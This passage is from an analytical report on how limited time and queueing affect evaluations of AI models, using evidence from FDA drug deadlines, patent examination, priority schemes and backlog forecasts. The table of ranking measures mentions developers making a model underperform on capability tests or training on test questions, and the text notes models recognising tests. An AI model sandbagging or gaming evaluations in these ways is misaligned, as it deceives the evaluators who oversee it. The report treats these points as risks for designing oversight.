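| 8 | 36 | 63% | 24% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 32% | 7.6 |

When demand doubles, the teams can keep the backlog at zero, but they miss more than six times as many problems. To avoid being misled, a forecaster should assume each case gets the promised time and count any shortfall as backlog, even if evaluators would hide it by working faster.

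Rushing every evaluation can still catch more problems than skipping some models, provided setup is short. If ten models come up each month and the teams evaluate five properly and skip the rest, they miss about 13 problems a year. If they instead give all ten half-length evaluations, they miss about 7.6 when useful work starts on the first day, but about 16 when setup takes 40% of the time for a full evaluation. The two approaches miss about the same number when setup takes about a third of the full time, which is plausible for AI evaluators who have to negotiate access and learn a developer's systems. A clean report from a rushed evaluation may also reassure people who would have been careful with an untested model.

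Missed problems shorten the queue, because a developer that isn't told of a problem has nothing to fix and resubmit. If every problem found leads to a complete repeat, each original case takes an average of 1.22 evaluations at full length and 1.16 at half length. A fall in resubmissions could therefore mean that developers are submitting safer models or that evaluators are missing more problems.

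### Drugs approved just before a deadline

FDA reviewers have had goal dates since 1992, so researchers can compare drugs approved close to those dates with the rest. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals cluster before the deadlines and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on sale. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple replied for the FDA side the same year and challenged the robustness of the result.

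Carpenter, with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues, returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data covering a longer period. They first used 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and twelve times as likely as in month eight. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in month six than in month four or month eight.

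For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months. When the deadline moved to 10 months, the peak moved to month 10, though it was less distinct. It is hard to explain this shift by anything except the deadline. The drop after the deadline also makes sense, since reviewers have less reason to hurry once a case is too late to count towards the target.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, Carpenter and colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before their deadlines with those approved earlier or later. They controlled for the disease, the number of existing drugs for it, the year of submission, priority status and the company's experience. The ranges in the table are calculated from their standard errors.

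| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, just before deadline against other times | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label | 3.3 | 1.2–8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5–32 |
| Discontinuation of a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8–2.9 |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The ranges are wide, and the result for dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

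A harder problem is that reviewers don't choose at random which drugs to finish near the deadline. They may approve the plainly good ones early and leave the difficult ones until last, and difficult drugs could have more safety problems however long the review took. The comparison group also includes drugs approved after the deadline, some of which were presumably even more difficult, so the comparison could either overstate or understate the deadline's effect. Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they matched drugs with similar characteristics, and when they compared against drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. They accept that neither check rules out hidden differences.

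Deadlines may do their damage at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If this explanation is right, reviewers may correctly approve a drug but put the wrong warnings on its label. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake because they interpret results after running the tests, so a fixed end date would mostly cut into the time for interpretation.

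In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report clear errors in the 2012 data and argue that the analysis omits obvious confounding factors. After cleaning the data and including those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. Two of the three had also signed the 2008 reply, so this was not a fully independent reassessment. But the alleged data errors are a serious concern, since a result that depends on a few rare withdrawals is vulnerable to them. A nonsignificant result also doesn't show that the effect is zero. On this evidence, the bunching is real, but how much harm it does remains uncertain.

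An earlier comparison, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act. This offers some reassurance about the user-fee programme as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of deadlines, because the Act also paid for more reviewers, whose work could have offset the harm from rushed decisions.

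Reviewers may also rush without any formal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 15% of US drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the December share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

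Patients reported more adverse effects from the drugs approved in these periods. The difference was largest for Decembers in which regulators approved many drugs after a slow start to the year, as one would expect if workload were the cause. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to be decided then. Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure, however, because drugs with more users get more reports.

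According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, an FDA spokesperson responded that almost 40% of approvals came in December from the 1980s until 1992, and that the share is now about 12% for drugs with a new active ingredient. If so, much of the December surge may date from 1992 or earlier. The review clocks may even have helped to spread approvals over the calendar year, while bunching them at similar points in each drug's review.

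Faster approval has benefits that none of these safety measures capture. Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, laxer reviews could benefit patients overall. Even then, there would be little reason to relax the standard only for drugs that come up for approval in December.

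### Patent examiners with less time per application

Patent examination allows a cleaner test of how having less time affects review, because the US patent office cuts an examiner's hours per application at each promotion, usually by 10–15%. An examiner at the top grade gets about half the time a beginner does. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

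Lemley and Sampat had earlier found that experienced examiners grant more patents, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2014). But experienced examiners differ from beginners in many ways, and those who stay may be more lenient than those who leave. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared each examiner with the same person at other grades. Because people wait different lengths of time for promotion, they could also separate the effect of a promotion from that of another year in the job. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so promoted examiners weren't simply getting easier cases.

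The table shows the hours allotted for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the grant rate across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since grade 7, in percentage points | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
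| 13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, with authority to sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the time patent examiners had for each application was associated with a rise of roughly 10 to 19 percentage points in the grant rate, which averaged 68%. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a beginner.

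Patent examiners err towards granting because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse is supposed to grant the patent. AI evaluations have a similar bias, since evaluators who run out of time will have found fewer dangerous abilities, and a developer can read a short list of problems as good news.

Other changes fit the explanation that examiners were short of time. Obviousness is the most time-consuming ground for refusal, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show it. Its share of all rejections fell by about five percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. Examiners also found a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in each patent, a rough sign that they searched less. That share fell by five percentage points, or by two after allowing for experience.

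Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the extra patents were weaker by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where examiners spend more resources on each application. Inventions approved by top-grade American examiners were seven percentage points less likely to receive patents in both places than those approved by beginners. This gap is hard to explain if promotion had only made examiners better at recognising good inventions, though it doesn't prove that any particular patent is invalid.

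Promotion brings one other change that could explain the results. At the last two steps, examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a supervisor's approval, and they might take less care when nobody is checking. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't formally change supervision. They then tended to fall again as examiners spent longer in a grade, and it would be odd for supervisors to relax on the day of a promotion and become stricter over the following years. Frakes and Wasserman concede that their data can't rule out supervisors informally checking less at each higher grade.

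In 2019 the two professors briefed congressional staff on a proposal, based on a later paper of theirs, to give examiners more time. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) called their conclusions about time "seemingly innocuous" but thought the idea of "bad patents" had badly harmed the patent system. This objection is about whether too many patents are invalid, so someone could agree with it and still accept that examiners with less time grant more patents.

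Within each grade, examiners' grant rates fell with experience, which suggests that people learn to find more problems in the time they have. In their ninth year at the top grade, examiners' grant rates were over five percentage points lower than when they reached it. This is somewhat encouraging for AI evaluators, although they won't have nine years to learn on the same kind of model.

### Shorter windows for testing AI

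Testers told Axios that their time with a model had shrunk from weeks to days, so they may be missing a lot. If a full evaluation took the 20 business days in the EU Code of Practice and caught 90% of serious problems, then under the model above, a three-day evaluation would miss 71% of serious problems. The true figure could be very different because nobody has measured the curve for AI. A few quick tests might reveal the most obvious dangers, but testing whether an agent can complete a long cyber attack may take more than three days to reveal anything.

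Extra staff can make up for a short review window when the work is reading transcripts, but not when a shared usage cap limits the number of test runs. In that case, f is the share of planned runs that the evaluators finish.

Evaluations can also become shallower even when the time allotted to them stays the same. If a model's ability to recognise tests doubles the work a proper evaluation requires, evaluators can finish only half of it in that time. Old tests can also become uninformative, so evaluators could run one in full and on schedule but learn almost nothing. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, described to Axios a "crisis in benchmarking" in which every model might score 95% on the same test, perhaps because companies train on it.

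Evaluators embedded in a company can start during training, which gives them more weeks to work. They don't necessarily get more time per model, since the model keeps changing and they would need to repeat some tests on the final version. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks earlier testing would help but wouldn't remove the underlying difficulty of containing something much smarter than its testers.

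### Measuring the depth of an evaluation

Hours are the easiest thing to record. A regulator could ask for the staff hours and test runs in each evaluation, and plot them against the number of models under evaluation at the time. If hours per model fall whenever several launches coincide, the evaluators are probably doing less work on each model to keep up. Software that halves the time for running tests would also lower the hours, but without lowering the quality. Recording the hours spent on expert review separately from those spent running tests would avoid most of this problem.

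The regulator could also have evaluators file a list of planned tests before they start, and afterwards mark which ones they skipped and why. The reasons would distinguish tests skipped for lack of time from those skipped for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, left out trials with human experts for Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier. Without a list made in advance, evaluators could plan fewer tests when they were busy and report that they had skipped none.

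Completion dates are also useful and take no extra effort to collect. If most reports arrive in the last two days before the deadline, regardless of which model is being evaluated, the deadline is determining when evaluators stop. People often finish work when it is due, so some bunching is harmless, and a regulator would treat it only as a reason to look more closely at those reports.

Examining review quality more closely means having somebody repeat part of the work. The US patent office already does this by checking a sample of each examiner's decisions for missed grounds for refusal and unreasonable refusals. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" for drugs, in which regulators would re-review some approvals from busy periods before making them final. For AI models, the second team needs more time or better access than the first. Otherwise, the two reports may agree only because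 both teams missed the same problems.

In a small field, even a good second team may find few missed problems. In the example of ten models a month that each get half the usual evaluation time, about 6% leave the evaluators with a serious problem still undetected, compared with 2% when evaluations get the full time. If a second team checked ten models perfectly, it would have a 48% chance of finding at least one missed problem after rushed evaluations and an 18% chance after full ones, so finding none would be weak evidence that the evaluations had been thorough. A regulator could learn more from the same number of checks by asking developers to plant a known flaw in a test model. Evaluators would miss about three in ten such flaws when rushed and one in ten when not. These tests also take up evaluators' time, and they show only how well evaluators find the kinds of flaws that somebody thought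 to plant.

Problems found after release are the most direct evidence of harm, but they come late and are hard to interpret. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that easily measured information from FDA reviews, apart from priority status and an existing boxed warning, generally didn't predict later serious safety events. It concluded that reviewers might not have been able to avoid those events with the data they had. Similarly, users may discover a dangerous ability in an AI model six months after release that no reasonable evaluation would have caught, or that depends on a tool that didn't exist during the evaluation.

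A fairer comparison uses models released in the same period, some after a full evaluation and others after a rushed one, and adjusts for how many people use each. For each problem found later, investigators would then check whether a test on the evaluators' original list would have revealed it, and whether the evaluators had time to run that test.

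## Which cases go first

Evaluators who can't examine every model promptly can choose the order. The simplest rule is first come, first served, which is easy to check but treats a dangerous new model and a minor update alike. Under a priority rule, evaluators sort cases into classes and take a case only when none is waiting in a higher class.

### What priority does to waiting times

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, studied lines of this kind, such as messages on a crowded channel where urgent ones overtake routine ones. Suppose a team always finishes the case it has started. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the average waits before work starts:

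urgent cases: R / (1 − ρ₁)

other cases: R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

Here ρ₁ is the share of the team's time spent on urgent cases, and ρ is the team's total utilisation. R is the average time left on the evaluation in progress when a new case arrives, counting zero if the team is free.

In the earlier example, one team takes a month on average to finish an evaluation and works at 80% utilisation. Under first come, first served, cases wait 4 months on average. If a quarter of cases are urgent and take as long as the rest, they fill 20% of the team's time, and R is 0.8 months. With priority, urgent cases wait 1 month on average and the others wait 5.

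The overall average is still 4 months, because a quarter of the cases wait 1 month and the rest wait 5. Prioritizing urgent cases doesn't change the total workload (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Queue with priorities*), so all the time they save is added to the other cases' waits.

| Share of cases classed as urgent | Urgent cases wait | Other cases wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 4.3 months | 4 months |
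| 25% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 10.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 14.3 | 4 |

Both groups wait longer as the urgent class grows, but the best size for that class can still be large. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* shows that, with two classes, the top one can include every customer who is "no worse than average", and practically everyone when the load is high enough. For example, if the cost of delay is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the formulas above put 69% of cases in the top class at 80% utilisation. That cuts the total cost of delay by 38%, compared with 19% for a top class containing a quarter of cases. A busy evaluation body may therefore gain more by picking out the cases that can wait than by picking out a few emergencies. However, the cases in the lower class would wait about nine months.

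Giving urgent cases priority can also hide a shortage of staff. If demand rises to 1.2 cases a month and a quarter are still urgent, urgent cases wait only about 1.4 months, but the backlog of other cases grows by 2.4 a year without limit. A regulator that published waiting times only for urgent cases would miss that growth. One safeguard is to move a case up once it reaches a certain age. Similarly, the US patent office aims to leave almost no application unexamined for more than 36 months.

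### Cost of delay per unit of work

A case's urgency and its length both matter, because a long case holds up everything behind it. The cμ rule, which David Cox and Walter Smith set out in their 1961 textbook *Queues*, takes both into account. Here c is the harm from each month of delay, and μ is the number of such cases the team could finish in a month. Evaluators take the case with the highest c × μ, which is the harm from a month's delay divided by the months of work the case needs.

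Suppose a flagship model needs two months of evaluation work, and each month of delay causes a loss of 8 units. An update needs half a month of work, and each month of delay causes a loss of 3 units. Dividing the monthly loss by the months of work gives the flagship a score of 4 and the update a score of 6, so the update goes first. The flagship then waits half a month, for a loss of 4 units. In the opposite order, the update would wait two months, for a loss of 6 units.

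If delay does the same harm in every case, the rule becomes to evaluate the shortest cases first. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applied Cobham's results to a workshop that repairs machines in that order. Unlike the priority classes in the table, this order reduces the average wait, because fewer cases wait behind a long one. But it also gives developers a reason to describe their cases as short.

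### Paying for priority at the patent office

The US patent office sells priority through its Track One programme. On top of the standard fees, a large company pays $4,515, a smaller one $1,806 and the smallest applicants $903, according to Schermerhorn (2025). In late 2025, Track One applicants received a first action about three months after filing, compared with an average of 22.6 months across the office, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *To Expedite or Not To Expedite* (2026).

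Congress limited prioritized patent examination to 10,000 requests a year until the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) set another limit. USPTO's *2025 Increase of the Annual Limit on Accepted Requests for Prioritized Examination* (2025) raised the limit to 20,000, after earlier increases to 12,000 and 15,000. The office had received more than 15,000 requests in fiscal 2024. JETRO (2025), Japan's trade promotion agency, counted 10,921 requests in the first eight months of fiscal 2025, a pace of about 16,400 a year.

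The office argued that the higher limit would not harm overall pendency because Track One cases are a small fraction of all examinations, several other fast tracks had ended, and the programme brings in resources for building capacity. But overall pendency is the wrong test, because priority can leave the average unchanged while ordinary applicants wait longer. The office receives roughly 480,000 applications a year. If 20,000 of them are each examined 20 months sooner and examiners do no extra work, the other 460,000 wait about 0.9 months longer on average. This delay stays modest because the office caps Track One at about 4% of filings.

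One advantage of charging a fee for faster review is that applicants know what delay costs them. Some patent applicants even benefit from delay. Wiggin and Dana point out that the patent office extends a patent's term to make up for its own delays, and that each extra day is worth nearly $3 million for a drug with $1 billion in annual US sales. Companies in that position won't pay for faster review, which leaves it to those who need it.

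Two of the office's cheaper fast tracks resemble the cμ rule. A pilot programme speeds up applications with one independent claim and fewer than ten claims in total, which should take less work. Inventors who are at least 65, or so ill that they are unlikely to outlive the process, can request priority for free because delay harms them more.

### Priority review and vouchers at the FDA

The FDA gives priority review mainly to significantly better treatments, and aims to decide on them in six months instead of ten. *Breakthrough Therapy (BT) and Fast Track (FT) Designations in New Drug Applications*, which covers 2013 to 2025, found a mean review time of 8.1 months for drugs with priority review and no other fast-track designation, and 14.7 months for standard drugs. This 6.6-month gap is wider than the four-month difference between the goals, so the priority drugs may also have been easier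 to approve.

Priority review has become common at the FDA. Pink Sheet's *Everything's Special At US FDA* reported that priority filings rose dramatically in fiscal 2018, adding to the stress on staff. Standard reviews were getting shorter, according to Pink Sheet's *Priority And Standard Review Times Increasingly Similar As Application Totals Diverge*, although the two-class formulas would predict longer waits for everyone. The FDA works towards a deadline for each case, so a larger priority class puts pressure on its staff before it lengthens waits. Fitting a ten-month review into six months takes the same total hours but about 1.7 times as many people at once.

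Companies can also get priority for a drug that doesn't merit it. In 2007 Congress created the priority review voucher, which a company earns by winning approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease. Congress later extended the vouchers to treatments for rare childhood diseases and medical countermeasures against threats such as anthrax. The company can use the voucher for any later drug or sell it. By September 2019, the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers and companies had redeemed 16, some for diabetes and arthritis drugs, according to GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020). Known sale prices ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million. Pink Sheet's *Priority Review Vouchers Post Lower Average Approval Times Than Priority NMEs* found that approval with a voucher came 3.9 months sooner on average than under standard review.

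It is harder to establish whether vouchers delay other drugs. FDA officials told GAO that the childhood disease programme substantially strained their workload, and that vouchers could force the agency to move staff off public health priorities. In 2016 the agency opposed renewing that programme, according to RAPS's *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*. But vouchers accounted for less than 1% of the FDA's reviews in any year from 2011 to 2018. The FDA doesn't track what vouchers cost it, so nobody can check whether the extra fee, about $2.5 million in fiscal 2019, covers that cost.

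A rough calculation suggests that vouchers delay other applications only slightly on average, but the delay could be noticeable in one speciality. Companies redeemed at most six vouchers a year in GAO's data. If six vouchers saved four months each, and that time came from 150 other applications, each of those would lose about five days. But if two vouchers went to a division with ten other applications, each of the ten could lose more than three weeks. The FDA gets 90 days' notice of a voucher, which it says may be too short to free the right reviewers. One researcher told GAO that the agency faces this uncertainty with every application. That is a fair reply, but other priority cases at least have a medical reason to go first.

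The incentive may not have achieved much either. GAO found three studies of how vouchers affect drug development, and only one detected an effect. All seven companies it contacted said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that profit from vouchers have a reason to say so.

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster scheme, the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, which aims to review products in one to two months if they serve one of five national priorities, including affordability and domestic manufacturing. Companies can't sell these vouchers. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal.

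The criteria leave officials a lot of discretion. Ten of the 22 drugs belong to companies that made pricing deals with the White House, according to the campaign group CSPI (2026). That raises suspicion of favouritism but doesn't prove it, since affordability was one of the criteria. Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals* objects that a company could earn a voucher by pledging to build a factory, and that there is no mechanism to enforce such pledges.

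The scheme also came at a bad time, because the FDA's main drug centre lost 1,093 employees in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA's New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma*. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. McGovern cites a Reuters report that the FDA has shelved the scheme, though the health department denies this. The FDA has awarded no new vouchers since its commissioner left in May 2026. A developer that planned a launch around such a scheme would have lost its place with little warning.

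### What delay costs for an AI model

To use the cμ rule for AI, a regulator has to decide how much harm a month of delay does, which depends on whether release waits for the evaluation. If it does, the public goes without the model's benefits during the delay. If the developer may release first, the public gets those benefits, but people are exposed to a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

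The same models can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of loss. Suppose a popular assistant with modest abilities and a powerful hacking model for a few hundred security firms each need a month of evaluation. The figures are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Model | Benefit lost per month of delay | Expected harm per month of untested use | Place if release waits | Place if release goes ahead |
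|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular assistant | 50 | 2 | First | Second |
| Hacking model | 10 | 20 | Second | First |

If developers must wait for evaluation before release, the loss is 50 units when the assistant is evaluated second and 10 when the hacking model is. If they can release first, the losses are 2 and 20. A regulator that copied FDA priority review, which favours the most beneficial products, would therefore get the order wrong under any rule that lets developers release first.

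The harm column should include only harm that an evaluation could prevent. This depends on how likely the model is to have a serious problem, how likely evaluators are to find it and whether the developer would then fix it. If a model's weights can be downloaded, an evaluation loses most of its value on the day of release, because the developer can't recall the copies. Such a model should be near the front of the queue before release and may be near the back afterwards. The cμ rule can't represent this well, because it assumes that each month of delay does the same amount of harm.

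Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend that government institutes concentrate on critical audits, where risk, uncertainty, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking developers' claims are all high. This advice is about who should do an audit and doesn't settle the order. If costly checks make an audit take longer, the cμ rule ranks it lower unless delay is also more harmful.

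Selling priority would work badly for AI. If models can't be released until they are evaluated, the richest developers could always buy the first places, and what they would pay depends on their own profits rather than the public's benefit. If models can be released before evaluation, a developer has little reason to pay for an earlier evaluation and may prefer a late one. Giving priority as a reward, for example to developers that grant evaluators deeper access, can move a model forward for reasons unrelated to that model, as the tradable vouchers do for drugs.

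### Ways to rank models, and how to game them

Regulators can't observe benefits or harms directly, so they would have to rank models by something easier to measure. Developers would try to move up the queue if they had to wait for evaluation before releasing a model, but if they could release it first, those who feared a bad result would try to move down.

| Ranking by | When the regulator can know it | What it misses | How to move up | How to move down |
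|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training finishes | Small models with strong abilities | Count computation from related runs | Train a smaller model on a larger one's output |
| Capability | After some testing | Abilities that nobody tested | Train on the test questions | Make the model underperform |
| Number of users | Only as a forecast before launch | Dangerous models with few users | Exaggerate the forecast | Launch in stages |
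| Developer's record | At once | New developers, and new risks at old ones | Hide incidents, if a good record earns priority | Hide incidents, if a bad record brings earlier scrutiny |

A developer's record is the most problematic of these measures, because developers benefit from hiding incidents under both release rules. Regulators also use incident reports for other purposes, so the loss of information could outweigh the benefit of the ranking. One remedy is to penalise developers for incidents they failed to report but not for those they reported promptly.

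The number of users matters most in combination with capability. Ranking by users alone would put Claude Mythos 5.1 near the bottom of the list, because Anthropic limited it to vetted partners. Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 differ by about one point on Anthropic's index, so ranking by capability alone would place them close together even if one had ten times as many users.

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, but it is the only measure of the model itself that a regulator can have months in advance. Regulators could therefore use it for reservations. A developer would book an evaluation place when it starts a large training run, and independent evaluators would use a short capability test near the end of the run to set the order of evaluations. The developer should not run this test itself, because it could choose whichever result suited it.

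### Submission limits and quick screening

A regulator could also limit how many cases each developer submits. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose from 40,363 in September to a record 42,152 in October, according to the Times Higher Education article *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

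One month can't show that the limit failed, since submissions might have risen further without it. But a limit per person does little if most people are already below it and new submitters keep arriving. Frontier AI differs in both respects, because it has few developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI together made at least 20 launches in a year. A limit of two launches per company in any three months would have cut their six launches between 1 September and 7 October to four at most.

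The effect of a limit on submissions again depends on the release rule. If release must wait for evaluation, developers would hold models back or submit several together, which smooths the work but delays useful products. If release can go ahead without evaluation, the limit exempts the extra models from evaluation, and the developer could choose which ones. Track One's limit avoids this problem because it restricts only priority requests, and anyone can still join the ordinary queue. In the two-class example, limiting urgent cases to a quarter of the total would keep their wait at about a month.

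Quick screening gives each model a short test and reserves full evaluations for those that look risky. The five teams in the earlier example receive ten models a month and can fully evaluate five. If a screen takes a tenth as long as a full evaluation, screening all ten takes one of the five available team-months, which leaves enough time for four full evaluations.

Suppose the screen flags four models, and these include 80% of the models with a serious problem. If a full evaluation finds 90% of the problems in the models it covers, the teams catch 72% overall. Under the earlier assumptions about rushed work, giving all ten models half an evaluation would catch 68%, and fully evaluating five at random would catch 45%. Screening beats rushing here only if the screen flags more than about 76% of the models with a serious problem.

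Nobody has measured how well short tests identify the frontier models that need full evaluation. Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than two larger models on part of one biology test, so a screen based on size or general ability could clear a model that needs full evaluation. Evaluators could estimate how often this happens by fully evaluating a few of the cleared models, chosen at random so that developers couldn't predict which.

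## How accurate past backlog forecasts were

A backlog forecast can be right or wrong about whether a backlog will form, when it will form and how large it will be. Most forecasts depend on assumptions about how many cases will arrive and how many people will be available to handle them.

A wrong forecast can therefore come from a good model. Suppose a forecaster expects six evaluation requests a month, assumes capacity for five and predicts a backlog of 12 after a year. If seven requests arrive each month and the backlog reaches 24, the model was right but the assumed arrival rate was too low. If arrivals and capacity both match the assumptions and the backlog still reaches 24, the model omits something, such as repeat evaluations.

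### Patent applications

The USPTO's forecasts are the easiest to check, because the office has counted unexamined applications in much the same way for years. The last column of the table shows the error the office would have made by assuming the backlog would stay the same.

| Forecast | Backlog at the time | Predicted | Actual | Error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in 2007 for the end of fiscal 2011 | About 730,000 | Over 1.3 million | 669,625 | Over 630,000 too high | 60,000 |
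| Made in 2010 for the end of fiscal 2012 | Nearly 720,000 | Just over 530,000 | About 608,000 | 78,000 too low | 112,000 |
| Made in 2024 for fiscal 2026 | 785,387 | 820,200 | About 756,000 (August 2026) | 64,000 too high | 29,000 |

A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the office's own forecast in two of the three cases. Three forecasts are too few to show that the office's methods are bad, and managers can't use a no-change forecast to estimate what another 500 recruits would achieve, which is the main reason to have a model. But a no-change forecast is a useful minimum standard for any new forecast.

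After the 2009 downturn, the office hired far fewer people than the 2007 forecast assumed, which should have made the backlog larger than predicted. The forecast must therefore have been too high either because fewer applications arrived than the office expected or because examiners processed more of them.

The office's 2010 forecast got the direction right, but the backlog fell only about 60% as far as predicted, leaving 78,000 more cases than forecast. The forecast depended on a set hiring plan. At 48 first actions a year per examiner, having about 800 fewer examiners than planned for two years would account for the gap, as would an extra 39,000 applications a year. The backlog totals alone aren't enough to tell whether either of these or a fault in the model was responsible. To find out, the office would have to rerun the 2010 model with the actual hiring, departures and filings. Anyone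 who forecasts AI evaluation backlogs should keep the original model and its inputs so that somebody can run this check later.

The 2024 forecast was close on how large the backlog would get but wrong about when. IPWatchdog reported that the office expected the backlog to peak at 820,200 in fiscal 2026 and fall to 780,000 by fiscal 2029. The backlog reached 837,928, 2% above the predicted peak, in January 2025, about 20 months early. It then fell below 780,000 by April 2026, three years ahead of the forecast. The office published the forecast in a notice proposing fee changes, so some applicants may have filed early to avoid higher fees.

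The office got more work out of the examiners it had, and this contributed more to the early fall in the backlog than hiring did. Its new bonus scheme alone accounted for about a third of the forecast's final error, and a forecast made in 2024 could hardly have included the effect of a scheme that came later. Hiring can't explain the early fall because, although the office beat its goal of 850 recruits in fiscal 2024, the federal freeze slowed hiring the following year.

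A forecast can also change the backlog, because managers use it to decide how many people to hire. The USPTO cut its hiring targets for 2020 and 2021 after overestimating a fall in filings, but this mistake probably explains only a small part of the later backlog. The office hired about 500 people in each of those years, according to its own figures. If it had hired about 640 a year, as it did in the next two years, it would have had about 280 more recruits, of whom perhaps 180 would have stayed for more than a year. Even if each of them had completed 48 first actions a year, they would have examined only about 30,000 applications by January 2025, while the backlog grew by almost 262,000.

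Rising attrition reduced the number of examiners at the office more than the lower targets did. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, 592 more examiners left than would have left if departures had stayed at the 2020 level. A forecast that predicted filings perfectly but assumed constant attrition would still have been badly wrong.

For an office this large, an error of 64,000 applications is about seven weeks of filings. A small AI evaluator has less room for error. If one team plans for 80% utilisation and receives 10% more models than expected, its utilisation rises to 88%, and the average wait before work starts rises from 4 months to 7.3 by the earlier formula.

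### Medical device certificates

The device forecasts are harder to judge because lawmakers acted on them. Medtech Insight's *EU Notified Body Figures Demonstrate The Scale And Timing Of Capacity Shortfall* warned that notified bodies might not review companies' products before the May 2024 deadline if the companies delayed their applications. *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, November 2022) reported that more than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024. Applications outnumbered completed cases by more than four to one.

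Four months later the EU extended the deadlines, so nobody can know what would have happened in May 2024 under the original ones. By June 2024, notified bodies had issued about 8,900 certificates under the new law, according to the Austrian institute's surveys. That is about half the number of expiring certificates, but the extension had already given manufacturers a reason to slow down.

A rough calculation suggests there would have been a shortfall anyway. In the fastest four months covered by those surveys, from June to October 2025, notified bodies issued 669 certificates a month. If they had worked at that rate from the start of 2023, they would have reached about 13,800 by the old deadline, more than 3,000 short. They probably couldn't have worked that fast, because fewer bodies were designated in 2023 than in 2025. But companies also withdrew some products, and the certificates for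 those never needed replacing. The warning that a backlog would form was therefore probably right, but the size of that backlog remains uncertain.

McCarty also noted that the gap between applications and completed cases was still growing. The gap turned out to be a poor predictor of a shortage of assessors. Among Team-NB's members, the gap between applications received and certificates issued grew from about 7,200 at the end of 2022 to about 12,000 at the end of 2025. By then some notified bodies were laying off staff, because many applicants had not sent their files.

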